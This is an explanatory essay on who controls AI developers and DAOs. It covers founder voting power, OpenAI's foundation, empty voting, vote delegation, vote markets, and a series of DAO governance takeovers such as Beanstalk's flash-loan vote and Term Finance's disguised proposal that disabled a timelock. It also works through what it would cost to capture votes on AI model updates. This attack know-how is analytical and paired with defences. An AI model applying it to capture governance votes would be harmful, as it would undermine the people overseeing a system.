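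OpenAI separates ownership from control in another way. When it restructured in October 2025, it announced that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would hold about 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Later fundraising has probably diluted those stakes. The foundation controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove all its directors, which does not depend on the size of the foundation's stake.

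The foundation also has direct power over model updates. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the restructuring, announced that the foundation's safety and security committee could require safeguards or halt a release. This is much closer to a vote on a model than anything Alphabet's shareholders have. But the committee is a handful of appointed people, and nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the structure took effect. A director who has approved a product plan at the company may find it awkward to block that product at the foundation.

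### The case for and against such control

Page and Brin defended unequal votes in a letter to investors before Google first sold shares in 2004, arguing that outside pressure tempts companies to give up long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. The argument is stronger for an AI developer with a safety mission. Suppose its managers want to spend three months fixing a dangerous fault in a new model, and a competitor will use those months to take its customers. The delay would mostly benefit the public, but shareholders would bear the cost. If investors could replace the board, directors might release the faulty model on time to keep their seats.

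Activist investors won 45 board seats in the first quarter of 2026, 41 of them through settlements, according to a count by the bank Barclays cited in *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026). The threat of a vote was usually enough to win a seat. Some of those campaigns may have improved badly run companies, but the investors were seeking higher returns rather than safer products.

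But unequal votes protect whatever the founders decide, including decisions to move faster or take more risk. Zuckerberg could outvote Meta's other shareholders even if they wanted more caution than he did. If the founders of a safety-minded company with unequal votes changed their views or misjudged a risk, its other shareholders could not remove them. At Anthropic, the trust's directors are a check, provided they are willing to oppose the people who run the company every day.

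Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing their 50.1% of the vote. For example, a founder with 2% of a company would lose $200 million if a decision destroyed $10 billion of its value. After giving away four-fifths of that stake, the founder would lose $40 million. In the model by Han and colleagues, the most dangerous shareholder has many votes and little to lose. But someone with little equity also gains less from rushing out a profitable but unsafe model. The pledge weakens the financial motive for both good and bad decisions, so the founders' decisions depend more on their character.

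### The people who vote other people's shares

Where no founder dominates the vote, a few intermediaries have much of the influence. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the 500 largest in America, and the fund's manager normally votes those shares. The largest such managers are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Proxy advisers, chiefly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, study thousands of ballots and recommend how to vote. Many institutions have followed their advice.

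Results therefore shift more when institutions change their minds than when individuals do. In 2021, institutions cast 42.4% of their votes for the average shareholder proposal. By 2025, Broadridge found, that share had fallen to 24.7%, while support among individuals had barely changed, from 19.8% to 20.6%. Weaker proposals may explain part of the fall, but legal and political pressure on institutions also contributed. Support from all shareholders rose from 24.3% to 27.9% in 2026, according to Randall.

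That pressure changed how the intermediaries worked in 2026. Vanguard agreed to pay $29.5 million to settle claims by Texas and ten other states over its voting on climate. For the first time, each of the three big managers split its voting staff into two independent teams, partly so that no team would control more than 5% of a company. Crozier and colleagues of Innisfree, a firm that companies pay to win shareholder votes, observe that the two teams often still vote alike. This can make votes look more dispersed than they are, as when one person owns two blockchain accounts.

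Proxy advisers also lost influence. A presidential order in December 2025 called for closer scrutiny of them, and several states have sued them or passed laws against them. Glass Lewis will stop issuing its standard recommendations in 2027 and instead offer clients several policies to choose from. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo announced that they would no longer rely on outside advisers' recommendations.

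JPMorgan built an AI-driven platform to run its voting. Such a platform could greatly reduce the reading required, one of the main obstacles to informed voting. It could also create a conflict of interest if its model came from a company whose shareholders were voting. If many asset managers used the same model, one error or bias could sway votes that appear independent.

Fund managers have also begun to give their investors some choice over how shares are voted, but few investors have used it. Vanguard (2026) reports that 507,000 people had chosen a voting policy for their share of its funds, up from 82,000 a year earlier. They held $151 billion of the roughly $4 trillion eligible, or just under 4%. They could choose from five policies but could not vote on individual companies. Investors holding about two-thirds of the $151 billion chose to follow the recommendations of each company's board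 (38%) or Vanguard's own policy (28%). The rest mostly chose a policy focused on financial returns (22%) or one focused on environmental and social issues (12%).

Exxon lets individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote their shares as its board recommends at every future meeting. They can exempt contested board elections and mergers, and they can override the instruction at any time. Crozier and colleagues describe the result as a lasting counterweight to activists and proxy advisers. Only one other public company, BigBear.ai, offers the same scheme.

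The scheme raises turnout without requiring anyone to read a proposal, which may suit shareholders who trust the board. But if an AI developer offered users the same option for votes on model updates, it could collect a permanent block of approvals from people who had never looked at an update. A quorum would then no longer be evidence that voters were paying attention.

### Empty voting

Borrowing shares for a vote is one form of empty voting, which means holding votes without the financial risk that normally comes with them. Another is to own shares and sign a contract under which a bank takes all the gains and losses on them. An investor who did this with 10 million shares would keep 10 million votes and have no stake in the share price. With contracts covering 15 million shares, the same investor would profit if the price fell.

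*The New Vote Buying* (2006), by the legal scholars Henry Hu and Bernard Black, describes one case. In 2004 the drug company Mylan agreed to buy another, King Pharmaceuticals, for about $4 billion. Many investors thought Mylan was paying too much, and its share price dropped. The hedge fund Perry owned about 7 million King shares, which would rise in value if the deal went through. Perry bought 9.9% of Mylan to vote for the purchase, and signed contracts that cancelled its exposure to Mylan's share price. It could then profit from its King shares without losing money on its Mylan shares if Mylan overpaid.

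Mylan and King abandoned the deal in 2005 before Mylan's shareholders voted, so Perry never controlled the decision. In 2009 the SEC fined Perry $150,000 for disclosing its stake too late, but not for empty voting.

The tactic would achieve little at Alphabet or Meta, where no outsider can buy enough votes to defeat the founders. An AI developer whose shares all had equal votes would be more vulnerable to it. An investor with a large stake in a competitor could buy shares in the developer, pass the risk of owning them to a bank, and help elect directors who would hold back the developer's next model.

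## How have token votes been captured?

Attackers have repeatedly used DAO votes to take millions of dollars without breaking any code. They borrowed votes, bought them, or found an organisation where hardly anyone else held votes, and the software then carried out the result. The stakeholders in these cases are holders of governance tokens and, at Term Finance, depositors.

### Votes borrowed for one transaction

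Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. An emergency rule let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately once it was a day old, and the software counted whatever votes each account had at that moment. In April 2022 someone filed a proposal to hand over Beanstalk's assets, waited a day, and took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. The borrower must repay a flash loan within the same transaction or the whole transaction is cancelled, so lenders take almost no risk and will lend huge sums to strangers.

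In that one transaction, the borrower turned the money into votes, passed the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost roughly $182 million, according to *Governance Takeovers* by Blockaid, a company that sells protection against such attacks. The borrower kept about $76 million of it.

This was a pure case of empty voting, since the attacker had no stake in Beanstalk once the transaction ended. Counting balances from before the loan would have stopped the attack. Even a short delay before execution would also have stopped it, because a flash loan must be repaid within the same transaction. Some projects remain exposed. In the summer of 2026, an attacker took over Unicly with votes borrowed for a single block, which is a batch of transactions recorded together on a blockchain.

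### A bloc that bought its votes

In July 2024 a group of investors called the Golden Boys, led by a trader known as Humpy, won a vote at Compound without breaking any rule. They had built up a large holding of COMP, Compound's governance token, and backed Proposal 289, which would move 499,000 COMP from the treasury into an investment vault. OpenZeppelin's *Web3 Security Auditor's 2024 Rewind* values those tokens at $25 million, or 5% of the total supply, and calls the proposal an attack. OpenZeppelin was Compound's security adviser, so it was not neutral.

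The proposal would also have given the proposers the votes attached to those tokens. Compound's turnout is usually 4% to 5% of supply, so the group would have gained about as many votes as everyone else normally casts, and could have used them to help pass later proposals.

Proposal 289 passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, a margin of 48,555 votes, worth about $2.4 million at the time. Turnout was about 13% of supply, roughly three times the usual level, so opponents had noticed the danger. Compound's software then imposed a two-day delay, during which Humpy agreed to cancel the proposal. In return, Compound's representatives backed a plan to pay 30% of its reserves each year to holders who staked (locked up) their COMP.

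This looks like attempted capture, though that is debatable. The group tried to take control of votes that belonged to the whole DAO, and its purchases won it a concession that its arguments had not. However, it argued that the vault would earn a return on idle tokens, and any holder could have staked COMP to share in the settlement. Vote counts alone would not distinguish this case from an ordinary win by a well-organised minority.

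### Votes that nobody had claimed

Term Finance, which arranges loans at fixed interest rates, also ran vaults that pooled depositors' money for outside managers to invest. The managers could change a vault's settings after a seven-day wait, during which depositors could veto the change. To vote, depositors first had to exchange their vault shares for voting tokens, a step called wrapping, and almost none did.

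Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against this kind of loss, reports in *Term Finance Governance Takeover* that five veto proposals between August 2025 and June 2026 received no votes. In the main vault for ETH, Ethereum's currency, one account held all the voting tokens, which totaled only 0.05.

On 17 August 2026 an attacker deposited 0.5 ETH in that vault, wrapped the shares and gained 90.7% of its votes. Four days later, the attacker gained every vote in five other vaults, which held the digital dollar USDC, by depositing $5 in each. According to Rekt's anonymously written *Term Labs*, anyone could submit a proposal, which needed 50% support and 5% participation to pass. Both percentages counted only wrapped shares, so the attacker could meet both thresholds alone.

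The attacker's main proposal copied the wording of Term's routine notices, which invited depositors to vote "yes" to veto a manager's change, but it contained 17 commands, the first three of which disabled the seven-day delay. Anyone could have read the commands during the six days of voting. Twelve seconds after voting closed on 23 August, the attacker executed the proposal and took 2,842 ETH. A second transaction 22 minutes later took $1.68 million from the USDC vaults. The total loss was $8.47 million, about 68% of everything in Term's vaults according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026).

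Within hours of the theft, Sawinyh (2026) argued in *Term Finance* that the attacker never needed a majority because the system treated silence as consent. By that account, the attacker held 0.017% of the ETH vault. But that is a share of all deposits, wrapped or not, and under the voting rules Rekt describes, the relevant figure is the attacker's 90.7% share of votes. After the theft, the largest depositor wrapped 2,837 shares. Had they done so before the attacker filed the proposal, they would have outvoted the attacker by nearly 6,000 to 1.

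Estimates of the attack's cost also differ. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) puts it at $951, while 0.5 ETH at the price on the day of the theft, plus $25, comes to about $1,220. Nexus Mutual's headline figure of less than $30 leaves out the ETH. By late August, Term had not published a post-mortem explaining why its rules allowed the attack.

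### Eleven minutes at Neutron

Neutron is a blockchain that went into long-term maintenance in 2026. Two applications on it, Astroport and Drop, still held about $9.5 million between them. Neutron's voters could replace the administrators of both, overriding the applications' own controls. In September someone submitted a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover", which looked like an experiment with AI but contained 11 commands to replace those administrators.

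About 11 minutes before voting ended, an attacker bought 31.6 million NTRN, Neutron's governance token, for $20,199 and staked them. Antipov (2026), in *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак*, reports that all staked NTRN was worth about $113,000. The purchase equalled only 18% of that, so it could decide the vote only because few other holders opposed the proposal. Opponents had almost no time to respond, but a rule like Arbitrum's, which extends voting when a proposal reaches quorum late, might have given them two more days.

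The active part of the attack lasted about 24 minutes. Toon (2026) reports in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* that Neutron's operators then halted the network, which trapped an estimated $5 million. The attacker had already moved some of the money to a connected network, Cosmos Hub, as ATOM, the Hub's currency. The Hub's validators, who run the computers that add transactions to its blockchain, stopped the entire Hub for more than 24 hours.

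The validators also moved 1.23 million ATOM, worth over $2.2 million, out of the attacker's account. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the tokens went to a wallet controlled by a group of validator companies. The attacker got away with $1.8 million.

Other DAOs faced similar attempts around the same time. In September an attacker gathered about 504,000 YAM tokens, enough to meet YAM Finance's quorum without any other voters, and proposed to take over the contract that delays and executes its decisions. Whale Alert's *YAM Finance faces governance takeover attempt* (2026) reported that $337,000 in assets was at risk. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* cites a researcher known as Spreek, who said that a last-minute vote in October gave an attacker control of Hifi Finance. The attacker created 25 million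 governance tokens, and about $1 million of users' collateral then left the platform.

### When an attack pays

Call the number of tokens an attacker needs n, the price paid for each P, and the price at which the attacker can resell them R. The attack is worth attempting if

chance of success × gain > n × (P − R) + fees.

Low turnout reduces n, the number of tokens an attacker needs, because there are fewer opponents to outvote and because DAOs whose members rarely vote tend to set low quorums. The difference between the purchase price P and the resale price R matters just as much, because an attacker who can resell the tokens for nearly what they paid gets control at almost no cost.

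Bonk DAO, which manages a treasury for the BONK token, lost far more than Neutron this way. Its quorum was 1% of supply. Hypernative, another security company, reports in *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) that an attacker bought just over 1%, or 882 billion BONK, for about $4.09 million. Holders of only 0.7 billion BONK voted against the attacker's proposal, which passed in July 2026 and moved about $20.5 million out of the treasury at once. The attacker then withdrew the $4.09 million in tokens too.

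A fall in BONK's price would have reduced the value of both the tokens the attacker bought and the ones they stole. If the price had halved before the attacker sold any, the stolen tokens would have been worth $10.25 million and the purchased ones would have lost $2.05 million in value. The attacker would still have made a profit of $8.2 million.

A quorum of 5% would have required about $20.4 million of tokens at the same price, roughly as much as the attacker stole. But in the median DAO, holders vote with 4.3% of the token supply, so a 5% quorum might have blocked ordinary decisions too. The attacker would also have had to tie up more money, but might not have lost much, since they would have recovered most of it by reselling the tokens.

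Failed or unfinished attacks can be just as cheap. The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026) reported, while voting was still open, that someone had spent about $1,800 on votes at Moonwell, a lending service, in March 2026 in an attempt to seize $1.08 million. The table compares that attempt with the others. Costs are what attackers spent on votes, before any resale.

| Incident | Cost of votes | Prize | Prize divided by cost |
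|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, April 2022 | Fees on a loan of about $1 billion | $182 million lost | Not known |
| Compound, July 2024 | About $34 million | $25 million sought | 0.7 |
| Moonwell, March 2026 | $1,800 | $1.08 million at risk | 600 |
| Bonk DAO, July 2026 | $4.09 million | $20.5 million taken | 5 |
| Term Finance, August 2026 | $951 | $8.47 million taken | 8,900 |
| Neutron, September 2026 | $20,199 | $9.5 million controlled | 470 |
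| | | $1.8 million kept | 89 |

The Compound figure is based on the market price of all 682,191 winning votes, although some may have come from outside the group. A ratio below 1 does not make a DAO safe, because buyers can still own their tokens afterwards, as they did in the Compound case.

Blockaid counted at least seven takeovers between 9 June and 6 August 2026, with total losses of about $22 million. Bonk DAO accounts for nearly all of that sum, which suggests that most takeovers are small. These are only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so they cannot show how often attacks succeed.

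### Defences and the people who control them

Recording balances before voting begins blocks votes gained through flash loans or purchases made minutes before the close, but it does not stop someone who buys early. It even helps a person planning a hostile proposal, who can collect votes before anyone else knows there is something to oppose. Term's contracts used recorded balances, so a depositor who noticed the proposal after it was filed could not have gained a vote on it by wrapping shares then.

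A timelock delays a decision from taking effect, which gives people time to withdraw their money or get the decision cancelled. Bonk DAO had none. Term had one that seemed good, but voters could turn it off and then act without a delay in the same transaction. Sawinyh recommends making any change to a delay wait out the existing delay, or preventing voters from changing it at all. This costs nothing and would have left the attack on Term visible for another week.

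The wait helps only if someone is paying attention and has the power to act. It also delays urgent repairs, so projects create exceptions for emergencies, which give whoever can invoke them more power than the voters who must wait. Beanstalk's attacker used such an exception.

Many projects appoint a guardian, a person or committee who can veto an approved proposal. Web3 is Going Just Great's *Moonwell faces $1 million governance attack* shows why holders might want one. While voting was still open, 68% of the votes opposed the attacker, but some people feared that more tokens would appear at the last minute and urged the team to use its "Break Glass Guardian".

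Guardians are also faster than voters. *Legitimate Overrides*, a study of emergency interventions in crypto, reports median containment times of about 30 minutes for small groups of key holders, 90 minutes for delegated bodies such as security councils, and days for token votes. Neutron's attacker needed 24 minutes, so even a typical small group would have acted too late without a timelock to delay the decision.

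A guardian would have faced a harder choice at Compound, where most of the votes cast supported the proposal. Cancelling it might have protected the treasury, but it would also have meant a committee could overrule the voters whenever it thought they were wrong. Attackers can also target the guardian, and one such attack caused a larger loss than any in the table. In April 2026 an attacker took over the administrative powers of the Security Council at Drift, a trading platform, and stole about $280 million, according to a Drift statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026).

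The validators of Cosmos Hub stepped in to protect Neutron, though nobody had appointed them to do so. They stopped a network used by many people who had nothing to do with the attack, and they moved tokens without the holder's consent. The holders of NTRN had no say in the decision. Few people would object to taking stolen money from a thief, but the same validators could freeze an account for a worse reason.

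A quick warning is sometimes enough to stop a takeover. Earlier in 2026 an attacker tried to take over hyUSD, a token fund built on the Reserve platform that had been dormant for more than a year. Reserve's developers received an alert as soon as the proposal appeared and told the community. Holders staked enough tokens against the proposal that the attacker gave up within 24 hours. Hypernative, which supplied the alert, presents the case as a success for its product, but it does show that a neglected project can survive if one competent team is watching it.

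### How far this applies to AI

Most of these targets were small, and several were nearly abandoned. A leading AI model would have far more people watching it, but voters might study a major new model and still ignore routine changes to its system prompt. Term's attacker succeeded with a proposal that looked like the routine notices depositors had already learned to ignore. Compound had active voters, and they were still outvoted.

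An attacker would also take longer to benefit from capturing a model update than from capturing a treasury. A thief can empty a treasury in one transaction, but winning a vote on a model update only changes how the model behaves. The developer can restore the old weights or system prompt if it has kept them and the rules let it act without another vote. Reversal would not undo harm done in the meantime, such as someone obtaining dangerous instructions during a week of weakened safeguards. Term's depositors knew within hours that their money was gone, but a slight bias in a model's answers might go undetected for months.

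Estimating the value of control is the more serious problem. A DAO can compare the cost of buying a majority with the value of its treasury, and raise its quorum if a majority is too cheap. An AI developer cannot make the same comparison, because much of the value of controlling its model lies outside the company. For example, a rival might want to delay the next release, an investor might have bet on a fall in the developer's share price, and a government might want the model to play down a war.

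Suppose a developer issued voting tokens worth $1 billion and holders usually voted with 10% of them. Outvoting them all would take slightly more than $100 million of tokens. If the buyer later resold these at a 10% loss, control would have cost about $10 million. Now suppose the buyer was a competitor with annual sales of $20 billion, and blocking a release for three months raised its sales by 4% in that time. It would take in an extra $200 million. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, it would make $20 million, twice the cost of the attack. Buying so many tokens might push up their price and make the attack more expensive, but a government with a strategic motive might accept that.

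Requiring voters to prove their identity would deter some attempts at capture. The attackers at Term, for instance, funded their accounts through Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where money comes from. An identity requirement would have done little at Compound, where the buyers campaigned openly and had no theft to hide.

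## Does delegating votes spread power or collect it?

Low turnout made many of these attacks cheap. The usual remedy is delegated voting, which lets people who won't study a proposal lend their votes to someone who will. In most DAOs, delegation has concentrated votes among a few delegates. On Arbitrum, it also gave one service votes to sell.

### How delegation works

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have one vote each. Ann delegates hers to Ben, and Ben delegates his to Cara. If delegation goes only one step, Ben can give Cara only his own vote, so he casts Ann's vote and Cara casts two. If delegates can pass on the votes they receive, Cara casts all three. One-step delegation is ordinary proxy voting, and most DAO software works this way. Delegation with more steps is called liquid democracy, although writers on DAOs often use that term for both.

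If Ann delegates her vote to Ben and he can pass it on, she benefits when he knows a better expert, but her vote may also end up with a stranger. Grossi and Nitsche (2025), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, attribute this worry to studying delegations as if they never changed, even though voters can take their votes back. But if a DAO records who holds each vote before voting opens, a token holder who dislikes a delegate's plans can withdraw only in time for the next proposal.

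The case for delegating votes is that it divides the work of studying each question. If all voters studied every question, they would repeat each other's work and have little time for anything else. If they voted without studying, chance and publicity would decide the result. In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) describe vote delegation as a practical compromise, which the German Pirate Party and Sweden's Demoex both tried on a large scale.

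### One expert against a crowd

Suppose a model update is either safe or unsafe, and each of n voters has a 60% chance of judging it correctly, independently of the others. If n is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

P(n) = the sum of C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Now suppose they all give their votes to one delegate, who is right 70% of the time.

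| Voters | Majority right if all vote | Right if one delegate holds every vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 5 | 68% | 70% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% |
| 25 | 85% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |

The delegate is right more often than a majority vote of five voters, but less often than a majority vote of seven. With 101 voters, giving the delegate every vote raises the chance of a mistake from about 2% to 30%, even though the delegate is better informed than anyone else. This is because individual mistakes tend to cancel out only when many people vote. If 25 delegates, each as well informed as this one, shared the votes evenly, they would be right about 98% of the time, as often as the full crowd.

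Two assumptions in the example favor the crowd. The first is that all 101 people vote. If only five did, the delegate would be the better choice. The second is that each voter is right more than half the time. If each were right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 would be right about 16% of the time.

Kahng and colleagues proved that no rule for delegating can guarantee an improvement on direct voting if each voter looks only at their own acquaintances. They required the rule to do noticeably better than direct voting in some large groups, and required any loss in other groups to shrink towards zero as the number of voters grew. Their model assumes that people delegate only to acquaintances who are more competent than they are, which should make an improvement easier to achieve.

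The simplest example is a group in which everyone knows the same expert. The expert is right 80% of the time and everyone else two-thirds of the time. As the group grows, direct voting becomes almost certain to succeed, while delegation stays at 80%. The general proof uses a few popular experts instead of one, and the loss it establishes equals the chance that they are all wrong. With three experts who are each right 80% of the time, that chance is only 0.8%. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that delegation usually does much damage.

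A central organiser can avoid the problem by capping how many votes each delegate receives. In Kahng and colleagues' proof, the cap must grow more slowly than √(log n), where n is the number of voters, and √(log n) is still below 4 when n is a million. This is a growth rate rather than a recommended cap, but it is far from the median DAO, where one delegate has over 40% of the votes. A DAO that imposed a cap would also have to stop delegates from opening second accounts.

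*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) reaches a more hopeful result by making assumptions about how people typically delegate instead of considering the worst case. Under these assumptions, delegation helps some groups and does no lasting harm to others, provided that the largest delegate's share of the votes shrinks towards zero as the group grows and that delegation raises average competence by a fixed amount. Many DAOs don't meet the first condition.

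Both results treat voters' mistakes as independent. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where people choose their delegates first and a public report then influences how they vote. Suppose 100 of 1,000 voters are experts, and a safety report is equally likely to be sound or misleading. The experts are right 90% of the time after a sound report and 40% after a misleading one, for an average of 65%. The other 900 voters ignore the report and are right 60% of the time.

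If those 900 divide their votes evenly among the experts, the group is almost always right after a sound report and almost always wrong after a misleading one, so it chooses wrongly about half the time. If everyone had voted directly, the votes of the 900 would have led to the right choice in nearly every case. The safest rule that Gilbert and colleagues propose is to delegate only to people who do better in both situations, but their model assumes that voters can already identify those people.

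People also seem to delegate too readily. In *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*, some participants could delegate to better-informed people and others could abstain. One experiment used a laboratory design, and the other was an online task in which participants knew less precisely who was well informed. According to The Living Library's *Liquid democracy two experiments on delegation in voting*, participants in both experiments delegated more often than the researchers expected, and groups with delegation did worse than groups in which everyone voted or people could abstain.

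### Who receives votes, and how they use them

*What happens when anyone can be your representative?* describes research by Hall and Sho Miyazaki on 18 Ethereum DAOs from 2021 to 2023, covering more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. Token holders had delegated only about 17% of voting power to someone else, and the average delegate voted on 33% of proposals. If large and small delegates voted equally often, delegates would cast less than 6% of total voting power on a typical proposal.

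Smaller token holders delegated most often, which is encouraging, and delegates who voted more were delegated more votes. But holders who already voted regularly were the most likely to delegate, so the system did little to bring in people who had not been paying attention. Participation did rise substantially when DAOs built websites that helped holders find a delegate.

Delegation websites can also concentrate votes. Messias and Ide point out that Tally lets holders sort delegates by how many votes each already has, which helps the largest attract more. In the Ethereum Name Service, one delegate received votes from 6,614 accounts. At Uniswap, by contrast, 92% of recorded delegations were from accounts to themselves, as holders must do before casting their own votes.

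Reputation and connections matter too. Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, found that people and firms affiliated with the venture capital firm a16z received more delegations at Uniswap, as did those with few votes of their own. The second group may include capable people who could never afford a large stake, but also delegates with little to lose from a bad decision. (Hall, whose research is more favourable to delegation, advises a16z's crypto research team.)

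It is harder to tell whether delegates vote as their delegators would, because people who delegate rarely record what they want. Messias and Ide used a language model to infer the interests of 391 accounts from forum posts, and concluded that delegations often don't match holders' priorities. They don't report how often, so their conclusion is hard to assess.

The best evidence on delegates' conduct comes from MakerDAO. *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?* (Fan, Shu and Xie, 2025) studied two years of its votes, up to October 2023. It counted a vote as correct if it supported a proposal that significantly raised the price of the governance token, MKR, or opposed one that lowered it. Delegates who were more often correct gained votes over the following month. A one-standard-deviation improvement added 1.5 percentage points to the growth of a delegate's votes, worth about $2,832 a year in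 extra pay to the average delegate.

Delegates who owned more MKR voted correctly more often. Those who held tokens that gave them interests conflicting with those of MKR holders voted wrongly more often, and the true effect may be larger because delegates can hide holdings in other accounts. No law requires delegates to put their delegators first. The token's price is also a narrow test of a good decision, since a delegate who approved a profitable but dangerous model update would score well on it.

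MakerDAO tried to use pay to spread votes out. A delegate with w votes could earn up to

$12,000 × min(1, √(w / 10,000))

a month, less any deduction for missing votes or failing to explain them. A delegate with 2,500 votes could earn $6,000, half the maximum for a quarter of the votes needed to reach it, and votes beyond 10,000 brought no extra pay. This rewards small delegates, although it also rewards a large one who can pose as several.

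### A market in votes on Arbitrum

LobbyFi pays token holders to delegate their votes to it, then sells the use of those votes one proposal at a time. By January 2025 it had gathered about 20 million votes on Arbitrum. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* (Colebrander and Nave) reports a delegation of 18.9 million ARB, which would account for nearly all of those votes.

A buyer can take the whole bloc at a fixed price or bid in an auction between supporters and opponents of a proposal. If the bids are too low, LobbyFi abstains, which still counts towards Arbitrum's quorum. Its staff choose which proposals to offer and can vote against any they consider harmful. When a proposal has a clear beneficiary, they generally charge about 1% of the expected gain. At that price, buying the votes is worthwhile if it raises the proposal's chance of passing by more than one percentage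 point.

In April 2025 an account named hitmonlee.eth paid 5 ETH, or about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in an election to Arbitrum's oversight and transparency committee. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* put the value of the underlying tokens at over $6.5 million, so the votes cost about 0.15% of the tokens' price. The buyer meant the votes for Joseph Schiarizzi, who said he had not asked for them. A seat offered nearly $100,000 in pay and possible bonuses over one year.

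Schiarizzi did not win a seat, although CryptoSlate's account implies otherwise. According to *DAO Discussion*, a debate on Arbitrum's forum, the purchase lifted Schiarizzi into the top five of 12 candidates, but only three seats were available. With five seats, the purchase could have decided who got the last one.

Some participants in that debate wanted rules against buying votes, arguing that a purchased seat damages trust in the DAO and gives the buyer influence without any stake in the consequences. One group noted that Arbitrum already restricted delegates from voting for themselves and proposed treating bought votes the same way. Others thought a ban would only drive sales into private deals, whereas LobbyFi at least published its offers. Holders could also claim a right to use their tokens as they liked.

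Another suggestion was to cap the votes that any one voter could give a candidate. A cap of 10 million would have forced LobbyFi to split its votes between at least two candidates. But a voter could easily evade the cap by dividing votes among several accounts, so it would work best against a seller that wanted to operate in the open.

Colebrander and Nave also describe a case in which paying for votes arguably led to a fairer result. In 2022 an attacker stole $80 million from Tribe DAO's lending pools. Tribe DAO voted to repay the victims, then reversed its decision. Two of the victims, Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, had lost about $21 million between them. They offered token holders over $9 million for their support, and Tribe DAO voted to repay everyone. A ban on buying votes would have blocked this campaign, but victims with less money could not have done the same.

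In November 2025 blockful, a company that studies the security of DAO governance, bought votes for itself in an election for Arbitrum's Security Council, apparently for 1.4 ETH. It announced the purchase as a stress test and said it would resign if it won. Delegates who had held back votes then used them to push blockful out of the top six, so it lost.

blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security* estimates that about 30 million ARB, then worth $8.5 million, would guarantee a council seat. Renting that many votes at April's price would have cost about $15,500, though LobbyFi did not have 30 million to rent. Emergency action needs nine of the council's 12 members, so an attacker with four seats could block it. By blockful's estimate, the tokens for four seats would cost about $34 million. The company also warned that Binance held more than 800 million ARB, enough to remove council members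 if the exchange, or someone who hacked it, voted with them.

Entropy Advisors accused blockful of creating the danger it then wanted to be hired to study, and of risking Arbitrum's reputation. Another critic, dzack23, warned that even a prompt resignation would disrupt a body responsible for protecting large sums. blockful replied that it had raised the problem privately months earlier and had failed to get a grant to investigate it. Its test showed that delegates could respond to a threat, but only after the buyer had announced it, which a real attacker probably wouldn't have done.

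By then Arbitrum had lowered its quorum twice in a year, as one of blockful's supporters pointed out in the same discussion. With as many votes delegated as when the DAO considered its current rule, 19.3 million votes would supply 11% of the quorum for a constitutional change, up from 9% under the old rule. Each rented vote is therefore slightly more valuable now. There is little public evidence on whether vote selling at Arbitrum grew or shrank in 2026.

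The market for votes still looks too small to take over the whole DAO. Colebrander and Nave estimated that an attacker would need about 200 million votes to win a fiercely contested proposal, and that vote sellers and lenders could supply about 75 million. Elections are easier targets because other voters split their votes among many candidates.

### When delegates leave

Holders of ada, the currency of the Cardano blockchain, must assign their votes to a delegate or to a standing option such as abstention before they can withdraw their staking rewards. This rule increases the number of delegated votes, but it cannot make holders monitor their delegates. In autumn 2026, two of the largest delegates, the wallet app Yoroi and the company EMURGO, announced that they would give up the role on 30 November.

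In mid-November, EMURGO and Yoroi, two Cardano delegates that planned to step down, still held 601 million ada in delegated votes, according to DRepTalk's *EMURGO and Yoroi plan to deregister as DReps on 30 November*. That was 11% of all votes held by Cardano's delegates. EMURGO had asked people to choose someone else, and its votes had fallen by 30% in about 25 days, while Yoroi's had fallen by only 4%. Many of Yoroi's delegators may not have heard the news, or may have planned to switch later.

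Both delegates said they would abstain from most requests for treasury money until they left, because they didn't want to commit funds beyond their term. They supported one for 9.6 million ada to build an evidence system for police forces, though, because they considered it strategically important. People had delegated votes to them for ordinary decisions, but the two would now vote only on exceptional ones.

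MakerDAO's delegation contracts expired after a year, so holders had to choose again. An expiry date would be useful for votes on model updates too, since users might otherwise leave their votes for years with someone who had stopped reading the test reports. But it would reduce turnout when people forgot to renew.

### AI delegates

An AI agent could read every proposal with almost no effort from the voter. Event Horizon, another service on Arbitrum, gives each holder of a voting pass an agent that can explain proposals, recommend a vote or cast one by itself. When Colebrander and Nave studied it, it had about 200 passes and 7 million ARB in delegated votes. The service casts all of these votes as the majority of participating pass holders decides, so if only ten took part, six could direct the full 7 million.

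*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. But most of these votes were one-sided. On 156 proposals where the winning side had no more than 60% of the voting power, the AI matched the result only 54% of the time.

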